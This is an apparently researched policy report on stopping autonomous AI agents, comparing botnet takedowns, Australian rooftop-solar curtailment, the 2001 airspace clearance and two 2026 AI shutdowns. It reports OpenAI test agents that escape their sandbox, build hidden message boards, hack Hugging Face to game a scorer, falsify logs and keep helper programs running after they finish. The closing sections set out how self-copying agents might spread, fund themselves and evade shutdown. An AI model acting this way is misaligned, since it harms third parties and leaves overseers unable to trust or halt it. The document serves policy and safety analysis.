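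This would not work if the agents themselves were the problem. A botnet's machines act on commands from a controller, but an OpenClaw agent acts on its own stored instructions, and the only controller police could cut off is its owner. Breaking the links between agents, as CrowdStrike did with Sality, would stop them from coordinating, but each could still work alone. The model provider is the closest thing to a control server, but an agent can switch to another provider.

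Remote removal would also be harder. Each deletion described above relied on malware that accepted commands or updates from a server without adequately checking who ran it. OpenClaw's developers have no central way to send out even a security fix. They could add a remote stop command and protect it with a digital signature, as Conficker's author did. A court might then be able to order them to use it, which was never possible with Conficker's author. But OpenClaw is open source, so owners who disliked the command could delete it from their copies. Careless owners would keep it, and a thief who stole the signing key could stop every agent that still had the command.

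Police could instead break in through security flaws, but this would mainly reach neglected copies. As with Coreflood, stopping the program would not be enough, so police would have to uninstall it or delete the agent's files.

The legal precedents are weaker still. The US warrants covered programs that criminals had put on other people's computers. The owners had no use for those programs, and the authorities could promise to leave everything else alone. Ines installed her agent herself, and its folder contains her customers' details and half-finished orders. An attacker's instruction might be in the same memory file as her notes, so someone would have to read the file to delete only the instruction. The clean record of Coreflood's 19,000 deletions is weak evidence that deleting agents would be safe, because no hospital depended on Coreflood to run its wards. Authorities may have powers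 over AI systems under other laws that would let them stop a lawful agent, but botnet cases do little to establish such powers.

Emotet's operators needed another criminal group's botnet to return, but Ines could undo a deletion from her own backup.

Remote removal, like a hosting cut-off, works best on unattended agents, which resemble the PlugX machines that their controllers had left alone. But police have no grounds for a warrant if a neglected agent is doing nothing illegal. If criminals hijacked it, a warrant limited to their code would leave the agent running with its owner's passwords and the same security flaws, which another intruder could find.

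## Rooftop solar and grounded aircraft: mass stops of lawful operators

Lawful equipment has been stopped at short notice before. These precedents are useful because botnet takedowns are a poor guide to stopping agents that lawful owners want to keep. Australian grid companies sometimes switch off privately owned solar panels, and US air traffic controllers landed about 4,500 aircraft on 11 September 2001. Air traffic stopped almost completely, but many of the solar panels kept running, mostly because of technical faults and poor installation.

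### Why a grid needs to switch off solar panels

Roughly a third of detached houses in Australia have solar panels. On a mild, sunny day the panels can supply most of a state's electricity, so grid demand, the demand left for power stations, falls steeply. Vorrath and Hannam (2026) report in *Mild winter and abundant rooftop solar sends grid demand to record lows* that grid demand in one state fell to just 2 megawatts, with rooftop solar providing 99.9 percent of supply.

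A grid is hard to keep stable when demand is very low. The Australian Energy Council (2021), an industry body, explains that some gas generators have to stay on to steady the system, so there must be enough demand to use their minimum output. Demand must also be high enough for the grid to survive a fault that disconnects a large generator and many rooftop systems at once. A state can usually send surplus power to its neighbours, so the danger is greatest when the lines between them are down or might fail.

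The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) can tell a power station to reduce its output, but it had no such control over household solar panels. South Australia introduced this control on 28 September 2020. Since then, anyone who installs a solar system in the state has had to appoint a "relevant agent", a company (not AI software) that remotely disconnects and reconnects the system when someone with legal authority tells it to.

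The owner authorises the company in writing. According to the Department for Energy and Mining's *How do I register as a Relevant Agent?*, the state's Technical Regulator works with the affected customers if the company becomes insolvent. The department's *List of Relevant Agents* (2025) shows that one company installs its own device with a mobile connection, while others use the internet to control inverters, the boxes that convert a panel's output into household electricity.

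Older systems are exempt until the owner replaces certain parts, and warranty repairs don't count, according to the Department for Energy and Mining's *Why is the Government of South Australia making these changes?* The state therefore didn't have to send an electrician to every existing roof, but in its first years the rule could cover only a small share of solar systems.

### The first order, in March 2021

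AEMO sends an order to ElectraNet, which runs South Australia's high-voltage lines, and ElectraNet passes it to SA Power Networks, which runs the local ones. SA Power Networks contacts the relevant agents, by telephone in the original scheme, and the agents' servers signal the inverters.

SA Power Networks first used this system on Sunday 14 March 2021. A line in Victoria was out for repairs, so South Australia might have lost its connection to the rest of the eastern grid, and AEMO wanted to keep the state's grid demand above 400 megawatts. According to AEMO's *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021), demand fell below that level at 1:43 pm (all times are in the grid's standard time). AEMO did not give the order until 2:31 because its procedure relied on forecasts, which kept predicting a recovery. SA Power Networks had been watching actual demand and had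 already started disconnecting panels at about 2:20. Demand was back above 400 megawatts by 2:43.

SA Power Networks cut about 71 megawatts, or 6 percent of what the state's rooftop systems were producing. Only 14 megawatts of that came from relevant agents, and that figure was the rated capacity of the systems they reported disconnecting. A correction that SA Power Networks adopted later would reduce it to about 10 megawatts. Another 17 megawatts came from large systems that SA Power Networks controls directly.

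The remaining 40 came from raising the voltage on local power lines, which makes some inverters disconnect automatically. This method needs no register or internet connection, and it can reach exempt systems as well as new ones. It again provided most of the reduction in November 2022, after South Australia lost its connection to the rest of the grid. WattClarity's *Curtailment of rooftop PV underway in South Australia* (2022) covered that event as it happened. But raising the voltage can disconnect home batteries that are helping to steady the grid, and it is unsuitable for regular use.

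### How many systems responded

AEMO's *Learnings from industry implementation of emergency backstop mechanisms for distributed resources* (2025) compares later orders and tests.

| Date and place | Systems told to reduce output | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022, South Australia | Systems with relevant agents | 30–40% of systems |
| 15 February 2024, South Australia | Systems in areas with a newer scheme, generating 11.1 MW | 4.9 MW |
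| 22 August 2024, South Australia (drill) | Systems with relevant agents | 49% of systems |
| 22 August 2024, South Australia (drill) | Systems correctly set up on the newer scheme | 76% cut exports to almost nothing, and 12% fell back to a low limit |
| 13 March 2025, Western Australia (drill) | Systems managed by the electricity retailer Synergy | 67% of capacity |

The 2022 figure probably includes some systems that disconnected because of the raised voltage. The 49 percent leaves out 18,503 systems that were sending too little power to the grid for anyone to tell whether they had responded. The share would be 34 percent if none of them responded and 65 percent if they all did.

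The August 2024 drill looks worse when measured in megawatts. AEMO estimates that in bright conditions the response would have been about 48 megawatts within 50 minutes, from systems that would have been generating around 260 megawatts. Part of the gap is deliberate, since many systems stop sending power to the grid but keep supplying the house. Still, a grid controller who expected half the systems to remove half the power would have greatly overestimated the reduction.

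The response rate depended heavily on which company managed the systems. Some companies got 80 to 90 percent of their systems to respond and others only 10 to 30 percent, and each company's results were broadly similar from one event to the next. This suggests that the companies' technology mattered more than the owners' attitudes. Nobody had tested the connections when the systems were installed. Some companies' servers could not handle so many signals at once. Each signal also went out only once, so a house whose internet connection was down missed it.

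Other systems responded too late. For four manufacturers, between 40 and 55 percent of systems took one to three hours to respond, and another 10 to 15 percent may have taken more than six. AEMO wants systems to respond within an hour at first, and eventually within about 15 minutes.

### A better scheme and its leftovers

South Australia began replacing the relevant-agent scheme for new systems in July 2023. Owners in eligible areas can either accept a permanent export limit of 1.5 kilowatts per phase (most houses have one phase) or export up to 10 kilowatts and let SA Power Networks reduce this when necessary. Between 85 and 90 percent choose the second option because they can sell more electricity.

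An installer tests the connection before leaving the house, and the system then contacts SA Power Networks' server every hour. If the system loses contact, it automatically reduces its exports to the lower limit. On 15 February 2024, this fallback accounted for 0.8 of the 4.9 megawatts the scheme cut.

Of the power that remained that day, 2.2 megawatts supplied the owners' own houses, as the scheme allows. Another 2.0 megawatts came from systems that had not passed the installation test, and 0.8 from systems that had passed but did not respond. The other 1.0 came from systems that were exceeding the permanent limit their owners had chosen. AEMO says systems that passed the test might later fail for reasons such as software updates, changes to the equipment or customers switching internet provider.

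More than 80 percent of systems passed the test only after about 20 months and growing pressure on installers whose systems failed. AEMO now expects 70 to 80 percent of systems to be correctly installed in a mature scheme, and 70 to 85 percent of those to respond to a mass order. The first figure is roughly coverage and the second is compliance. Their product is a response of about 50 to 68 percent, so a third to a half of the systems would keep running even though the shutdown requires no action from their owners.

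A more robust channel does not solve this if installers neglect it. Queensland sends its signal along the power lines, so it doesn't need an internet connection. But only about 71 percent of the systems that needed a receiver had one, and only 26 percent of those worked correctly at first inspection. This means about 18 percent of the systems that needed a receiver had a working one, although repairs have since raised that share.

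Victoria has required new small solar systems to accept remote control since October 2024. By June 2025 about 70 to 80 percent were connected correctly, but nobody had tried to switch them all off at once. Houses without internet access are exempt if their owners accept a low export limit. SolarQuotes' *Problems With Victoria’s Emergency Backstop For Solar Drag On* reports that this exemption was inappropriately sought for some installations.

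Regular testing has helped. Synergy tests all its systems twice a year, and if one manufacturer's systems perform badly, it stops counting on any of them until the manufacturer fixes the fault. SA Power Networks now runs an annual test and scheduled the latest for 25 August 2026 (Heynes, 2026, *SA Power Networks to test emergency solar shutdown capability across South Australia*).

### Clearing US airspace in 2001

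On 11 September 2001 hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center at 8:46 and 9:03 am. At about 9:25 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages US air traffic, stopped take-offs across the country. A third airliner hit the Pentagon at 9:37. A few minutes later Ben Sliney, on his first day as national operations manager at the FAA's command centre, ordered controllers to land every aircraft at the nearest airport. The fourth hijacked plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03. By 12:16 pm the airspace was clear of commercial and private flights. About 4,500 aircraft landed safely, according to the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry.

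Nobody had given such an order before, but each pilot received a fairly ordinary instruction. Controllers direct pilots by radio all day, so both sides already knew the link worked. Airline pilots can lose their licence for disobeying a controller. They also had little reason to stay in the air once they heard about the attacks.

Controllers could see on radar which planes had changed course, and could call any pilot who had not. A plane whose pilot ignored the order would still have had to come down within hours for lack of fuel. The FAA had already stopped take-offs, so landings steadily reduced the number of planes in the air, although flights from abroad were still arriving.

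These advantages did not cover every aircraft. Small private planes could legally fly in some areas without talking to a controller. Hijackers switched off the transponder, which identifies a plane on radar, on three of the airliners they seized. Controllers lost track of one of these planes, which later hit the Pentagon, for more than half an hour. The order could not make hijackers land, but once all the other planes were on the ground, any plane still flying would have been much easier to notice.

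### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Both stops relied on several of the same conditions, which were much stronger for aircraft. The last column describes self-hosted agents such as Ines's.

| Condition | Rooftop solar in South Australia | Aircraft in 2001 | Self-hosted AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | 90–95% of new systems | Nearly all aircraft, and licensed pilots | No general register |
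| Tested channel | Yearly test, with hourly contact on newer systems | Radio in constant use | No common stop channel |
| Legal duty | New systems must accept remote control | Pilots must obey controllers | Varies by country |
| Feedback on who has stopped | Electricity meters, mostly checked afterwards | Radar and radio, within minutes | Partial, from hosting companies and model providers |
| Safe stopped state | The house uses grid power | On the ground | Depends on the agent's task |

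Registration is difficult to enforce even for equipment on a roof. SA Power Networks found that 5 to 10 percent of new solar systems had not been registered with it as required. AI agents are far easier to hide than solar panels, and one owner can create many in an afternoon. A duty to register would probably bring in careful businesses first, which are the easiest to reach anyway.

A stop channel looks more feasible. An OpenClaw agent's heartbeat contacts its model every 30 minutes, twice as often as the newer solar systems contact their server. The model provider could reply with a standard stop message, and the agent software could finish any urgent step and shut down. This would reach even unattended agents. But developers would have to agree on the message, and owners could remove the code that acts on it. An agent whose model runs on its own machine would never receive the message.

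The legal duty worked partly because it was imposed before the emergency. South Australia attached it to the installation of a solar system, when the owner was already dealing with an electrician and the grid company, and the FAA attached it to a pilot's licence. For agents, the nearest equivalent is opening an account with a hosting company or model provider. A rule that applied only to new agents might spread faster than the solar rule, because people replace software much sooner than solar panels, which last for decades. It would not cover agents that nobody updates, just as the solar rule does not cover older systems.

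Checking that agents have stopped is a bigger problem. In 2021 SA Power Networks had to rely on relevant agents' own reports of what they had disconnected, but AEMO has since used household meters to see which systems stopped exporting. AI agents have no comparable meter. A model provider can't tell an agent that has stopped from one that has switched providers, and a hosting company may not know whether a server is running an agent. The FAA could look for planes still flying, but an AI agent that ignored a stop order would not stand out.

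Aircraft have to land to refuel, and solar panels stop generating at sunset. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is prepaid credit that its owner has to renew by hand.

Solar owners also have little reason to resist, since they usually lose only a few hours of exports, worth far less than the $400 that stopping would cost Ines. The response was still only 50 to 68 percent, and a similar scheme for agents could easily get a lower one.

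### The cost of stopping everything at once

The first solar switch-off affected about 12,500 households, which had to buy electricity from the grid and received no compensation, according to Renew Economy's *Regulatory over-reach*. The article draws on IEEFA's *Blunt Instrument*, a briefing note in which an energy research institute disputes the engineering case for such orders. AEMO's own review partly supports the critics, because it found that the grid had remained secure while demand was below 400 megawatts. Conditions were better than those the threshold was based on, and AEMO later replaced the fixed threshold with one that reflects forecast conditions. But AEMO also estimated that demand would have fallen to about 300 megawatts if nobody had acted.

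Switching equipment back on can also go wrong. After the August 2024 drill, more than 99.7 percent of the roughly 28,000 systems that had responded were exporting again within a week. Twenty-six took more than a month, and six still appeared to be off the following May. Restarting agents would probably be harder, because orders, prices and passwords may change while the agents are off. Ines would have to check what commitments her agent had made before letting it continue.

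Landing 4,500 aircraft cost far more. Congress later gave airlines up to $5 billion in compensation for the shutdown and the losses that followed. Canada took in more than 200 diverted flights, and 38 of them landed at Gander, a town of about 10,000 people, with more than 6,000 passengers and crew. A harmless pilot could also be mistaken for a hijacker. The crew of Korean Air Flight 85, on its way to Alaska, sent a hijack signal after a misunderstanding, and fighter jets followed the plane until it landed safely in Canada.

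The FAA made the stop safer by halting take-offs first, then giving pilots time to reach a runway. An order to stop agents could likewise block new agents and new tasks first, then give existing agents an hour to finish payments or hand work to a person. That hour would be too long if the agents were publishing stolen records. An agent scheduling nurses would need an exemption or a human replacement, and Victoria's experience suggests that some people would claim exemptions they did not deserve.

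If too few solar systems respond, grid companies can disconnect whole local power lines, including houses that have no solar panels. No Australian region has yet used this last resort to deal with low demand. A hosting company that suspended every server it suspected of running an agent would similarly cut off customers who weren't running one.

If every agent automatically stopped whenever it lost contact with a central server, even unattended agents would stop without anyone having to find their owners. But a fault at the server, or an attack on it, would also stop them all when there was no emergency. AEMO raises the same concern about solar systems that reduce their output when they lose contact, because a communications failure could cut the power they supply when demand is high.

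## Two AI shutdowns in 2026: Anthropic's withdrawn models and OpenAI's escaped test agents

Customers use AI companies' most advanced models over the internet, so these companies already have the kind of remote shutoff that South Australia required for solar panels. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic used it to withdraw two models from all its customers within hours of a government order. A month later OpenAI had even more control over its own test agents, but more than a week passed before it used that control, because it did not know that about 700 of the agents were attacking another company.

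### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

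Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the formal order arrived at 5:21 pm. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the order and about nine hours after the call.

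The order was an export control, a rule that normally restricts foreign access to sensitive technology. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

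A provider ordered to cut off dangerous agents would face a similar choice, because it can't easily tell their calls from other customers'.

Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed the reasons for it. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found using Fable 5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security executive it had shared Amazon's report with, also told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to the findings. If Anthropic and Moussouris are right, the withdrawal did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

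The withdrawal did take a tool away from defenders. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, two weeks after the order, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

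### What users did without Fable 5

The withdrawal showed what people do when a model disappears overnight. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) tracked the pull requests, or proposed changes to a program, of 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which normally labels its work with the model's name.

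While Fable 5 was available, 82.3 percent of these developers' pull requests named it. During the suspension, 0.9 percent did, and 74.6 percent named Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model Anthropic still offered. The 0.9 percent may be labelling errors, since nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5 then.

The developers each opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after the model returned, which suggests that withdrawing it hardly interrupted their work. The share accepted within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance. Developers accepted 95 percent of a sample of these changes themselves, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of their quality.

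Only 26.9 percent of pull requests named Fable 5 in the two weeks after it came back. Some developers may have found that they didn't need it. Price may also have mattered, because Anthropic at first limited how much subscribers could use it and then charged extra.

These developers could easily switch to another model from the same company, under the same account. They had also used Fable 5 for at most three days, so they had little time to become dependent on it. Losing every Anthropic model would have been a harder test.

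Cosmic, a software platform, automatically rerouted its customers' agents to Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* warns customers that those agents will stay on Opus 4.8 until somebody switches them back.

Switching models by hand can cause more problems. In *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night* (Kondratiuk, 2026), a developer describes moving an important workflow to a backup model the morning after the cut-off. The developer had to restructure the instructions, the two models formatted their requests to other programs differently, and one step did nothing but reported no error. If Ines's agent failed this way after switching models, it might take a customer's money and never order the book.

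### Programs that nobody is watching

Developers who are working with a model notice within minutes that it has gone, so the permanent retirement of old models is a better guide to what happens to neglected agents. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined thousands of changes that programmers made to open-source software after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced such retirements.

An estimated 82 percent of moves away from a retired model came after its shutdown date, and the median move came 39 days after that date. Of the late moves, 9 percent came within a week of the shutdown, 27 percent within a month and 55 percent within three months.

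One reason is that 94 percent of the programs had the model's name written into their code, so someone had to edit the code to change it. Only about 3 percent had a layer that could send requests to different models, and those programs were no quicker to move. Of all the moves, 8 percent were to another provider.

These figures don't directly measure how long programs were out of action. Reviewers classed 40 percent of the late changes as repairs to a working product and 45 percent as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Kim also counted only programs that somebody eventually changed, which leaves out those their owners had abandoned, so the share that stayed broken must be higher than the figures suggest.

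Some programs kept running without a working model and gave no sign of trouble. One that identified breeds always answered "Golden Retriever", so it would have been hard to tell from outside that it had lost its model.

With longer notice, a much larger share of the moves came before the shutdown. When Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, 89 percent of the moves came after the shutdown, compared with 13 percent when OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close one of its services. Anthropic's customers had no notice in June, but most of those in Hua's study still switched within a day.

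### How many agents a cut-off would stop

Suppose 70 percent of 10,000 agents use one provider. The provider refuses all requests from these agents, and half of them automatically switch to another company's model. The cut-off stops 3,500 agents and leaves 6,500 running, of which 3,000 never used the provider and 3,500 have switched. In general, if a provider serves a share *p* of the agents and a share *f* of those can switch, the cut-off stops *p*(1 − *f*) of the population, here 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent.

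The result depends heavily on *f*, which nobody has measured for self-hosted agents. If *f* were 3 percent, the share of Kim's programs with a switching layer, the cut-off would stop 6,790 agents. *f* is probably higher, because OpenClaw can fall back on a second model if its owner has set one up.

Owners would get some of the 3,500 stopped agents running again. If they repaired them at the pace of the late changes in Kim's study, about 315 would be running after a week, 945 after a month and 1,925 after three months, when 8,425 of the original 10,000 would be running. This estimate probably overstates how many unattended agents would return, since nobody would repair them, and understates how quickly determined operators would act, since they could repair theirs the same evening.

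A joint cut-off by several providers would also have to include the companies that resell their models. Anthropic sells access directly and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and in July it had to restore access on those companies' services too.

Withdrawing only the most capable model, as Anthropic did, stops far fewer agents than refusing all requests would. It can still reduce harm if the danger comes from an ability that no other model has. But an agent that sends fraudulent invoices doesn't need such an ability and would work about as well on last year's model.

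### Models that nobody can withdraw

Even if every company that sells access to models cut the agents off, they could switch to open-weight models. The developer of such a model can stop offering it for download but can't delete the copies people already have. If one in ten of the 10,000 agents had a downloaded model ready, 1,000 would keep running.

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. Kimi K2.7, an earlier version, was among the models that found the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests.

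The lag gives defenders some time when a new model has a dangerous new ability, but it helps much less against agents doing ordinary work. Hua's developers got just as much done with Opus 4.8 as with Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 scored 11 points lower on a standard coding test.

Running the largest downloadable models takes expensive hardware, so many operators would rent access from hosting companies. Those companies could also refuse service, but there are many of them. Ines could run a smaller model at home, but it would be slower and make more mistakes.

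It is easier to cut off every model at once inside one organisation. On 4 November 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced AI Kill Switch, which lets customers quickly control access to AI models and is meant to lead to coordinated containment of agents. Such a product could help the British company that had no central way to turn off its OpenClaw agents. But it works through the customer's own security system, so it would presumably miss an agent on an employee's home computer, and it could not stop agents run by anyone else.

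### OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was not supposed to have internet access.

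Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and the agents that caused the trouble were mostly working on those. Many of these agents had also learned in training to keep trying for a very long time.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 8 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another through a service that supplied them with software. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI for six days without pay. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

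The agents used previously unknown flaws in the software service to reach the internet. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that the agents could fool it into passing them. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took passwords and some private data.

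Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled stolen passwords. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had driven the attack or who was running it.

Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off. Over the following days the agents attacked OpenAI's internal network, and on 19 July they gained full control of one of its research clusters. Hugging Face's defences may not have been the only reason the attack on it ended. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell partly because many of the agents, including all the main coordinators the researchers had identified, had reached the end of their runs by the morning of 12 July. An agent like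 Ines's has no such end point and could have kept trying.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like hacking. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own machines. Withdrawing commercial models from everyone in an emergency could likewise leave other defenders dependent on models they had already downloaded.

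### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI controlled the model, the agent software and the machines, so it could have ended the test at any time. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows how many chances the company had to do so.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet during training | Did not pass the significance on to the leaders of the July response |
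| 27 June | An alert about suspicious activity, which they traced to an ExploitGym test | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken over the software service, after it crashed | Rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Began stopping the ExploitGym tests |
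| 20 July | Passwords stolen from Hugging Face among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test completely |

On 27 June, the responders knew which test was responsible and that its agents were using the software service as a message board. They could have stopped the test but judged that they didn't need to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision.

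The rebuild in early July erased the message board as a side effect. The people leading the response did not yet understand what the agents had been using it for. By 8 July the agents had built another message board.

OpenAI took longer to shut down all use of its internal research model than to stop the test. By 23 July its staff had reported that all work using the model and its close relatives was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic. OpenAI had missed this version even though it controlled its own machines and had a strong reason to hurry. A shutdown of agents run by thousands of operators would probably miss many more.

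Some of what the agents had made also outlasted them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator access. Other agents had set up small automatic programs that reported to the message board after the agents had finished.

### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

Since August, OpenAI's monitoring has covered the written reasoning of its most capable models when they use tools in training and tests. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the system pages someone at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity.

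The staff who handled the alert on 27 June would probably have had to pause the test under this rule, because they knew the activity was real. An hour is also much better than the eight days between the first attack on Hugging Face and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that judgement after studying the incident closely.

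The monitoring depends on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what they are doing (Fortune, 2026). The agents in July also falsified records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records they examined. As far as the researchers could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but false records could also mislead a human responder.

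Someone still has to respond to an alert before a test is paused. OpenAI is working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds, and on a tool to find and halt tests across the whole company. Neither was finished in August. OpenAI also paused some of its training for two weeks, which shows that it was willing to accept substantial disruption once it understood the problem.

### A known target and an unknown one

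The order to Anthropic named two models, so the company knew exactly what to stop and could refuse all requests for them. This cut off access quickly and almost completely, but it did not shut down the agents that used the models. OpenAI could shut down the agents themselves by ending the test they were in, but this didn't help until somebody realised that they were doing harm. Perez notes that neither company was acting under a law designed for stopping AI.

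Independent operators would face the same problem as OpenAI, but with no central way to shut down all the agents. Suppose the 700 attacking agents had belonged to 700 people like Ines. Hugging Face could have defended itself in the same way, but it would then have had to find 700 owners. OpenAI recognised its own agents by comparing stolen passwords with Hugging Face, whose records also contained the name of an OpenAI server. Each of the 700 owners would have had to make a similar discovery, and few would have had security staff to help.

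Hugging Face could have traced the internet addresses behind the attack and asked hosting companies to suspend the machines using them. But OpenAI's agents had sent some of their traffic through a program they had also broken into, which belonged to a customer of another cloud company. Suspending the machine at that address would have shut down the customer's program and left the agents running.

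## Agents that no owner can stop

OpenAI could end its agents' attack because it owned the machines they ran on. An essay about the incident, *on the loose*, points out that the agents did not copy their model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a model) or try to get hold of other computers. If an agent had set up a copy elsewhere, the copy could have kept running after the owner switched off the original. An OpenClaw agent would not need the weights to do this, because it can rent a model from somebody else.

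### Copying a folder instead of a model

The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* compares the 50 kilobytes of text that define an OpenClaw agent with a 500-billion-parameter model, which fills about a terabyte. Uploading a terabyte takes more than nine days over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second. Uploading the text files takes a fraction of a second, or about one second if the agent's history and to-do lists bring them to a megabyte. AI companies also guard their models' weights, while anyone can download the agent software.

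The copy still needs a machine to run on and, later, money. The essay lists free hosting from Oracle, Render and Hugging Face that would be enough to start with. To pay for more hosting, an agent might use its owner's card, take on online work, trade, ask for donations or run scams. Many early attempts to have agents fund themselves failed, and the essay describes the successes as hard to separate from hype.

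People may also help agents spread. The creator of a project called Automaton wanted to release self-copying agents. Another project, Moltbunker, advertises a network on which agents could run with no company in charge. According to the essay, Moltbunker may be a cryptocurrency scam, and a reader who looked into it found no working demonstration.

### Four ways to stop the copies

According to the essay, an agent might be shut down through its hosting, its model access, its money or flaws in its software. The expected difficulty ranges from low to very high, depending on how the agent runs.

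Hosting companies can easily delete a copy that runs openly on an ordinary server, once they know about it. The essay suggests that they look for servers that call language models frequently, but that would also pick out Ines's agent and every other lawful one. Creating servers, opening accounts with throwaway email addresses and copying files off the server might be better signs, but as one reader replied, other automated programs do these things too.

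In March the author thought that model providers had the most power, because only a few companies sold models good enough to run an agent for long. They have probably lost that advantage, because the best open-weight model should by now be better than any model sold in March.

Banks can block a card, but cryptocurrency is harder to block. The author did not know how hard it would be to shut down a token, a digital coin that anyone can issue, but suspected that agents could switch to new tokens faster than anyone could shut down the old ones. A reader answered that anyone can trace tokens, though nobody can shut them down, so an agent would need to launder its money to hide. Tracing would mainly help defenders find the companies that the agent pays, and they would then have to persuade those companies to act.

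Exploiting software flaws is the least predictable way to stop these agents. Copies that run the same version share the same flaws, so one break-in method could stop many of them. But an agent that can set up a server can presumably also install updates that fix those flaws.

A running copy needs a machine, a model and usually some money, so defenders can stop it by completely taking away any one of these. This is what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot problem, in which the most successful effort determines the outcome. But one willing supplier of each resource may be enough to keep the copy running.

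### Whether selection favours the survivors

The essay also claims that self-copying agents would evolve. Evolution requires copies that differ, pass on their differences and survive at different rates. An agent can change by adding one line to its own files, and its copies inherit the line. If the largest hosting company closed the accounts of all the agents it found, agents with instructions to use smaller companies would survive and pass those instructions on. The author expects that, over time, the remaining agents would be better at spreading and more inclined to do it. Unlike a computer virus, an agent can also improve itself deliberately.

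One reader compared this with antibiotic resistance and said that about the worst thing defenders could do is make copying harder until the number of agents falls, then stop before it reaches zero. The author agreed, provided that the agents had already begun to evolve. Agents left after a failed shutdown could then be harder to remove than the ones it caught, so a removal rate that shrank the population in the first week might not be enough by the tenth.

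Selection does not guarantee success, however. All the agents that use one model share its limits, whatever their files contain. Agents that modify themselves may also lose abilities, as *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes. According to the essay, many evolutionary lineages die out, and the outcome depends on how well the agents hide and how the average change affects them.

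The same reader expected agents to make many cheap copies of themselves instead of a few well-funded ones. An agent with one unit of the cryptocurrency ether could give it all to a single copy, enough for about 500 million tokens (the fragments of text that model providers charge for). Or it could give a hundredth to each of 100 copies, enough for about 5 million tokens each. If a thief emptied one copy's wallet, the other 99 would keep running. But each copy would have little time to start earning before its money ran out.

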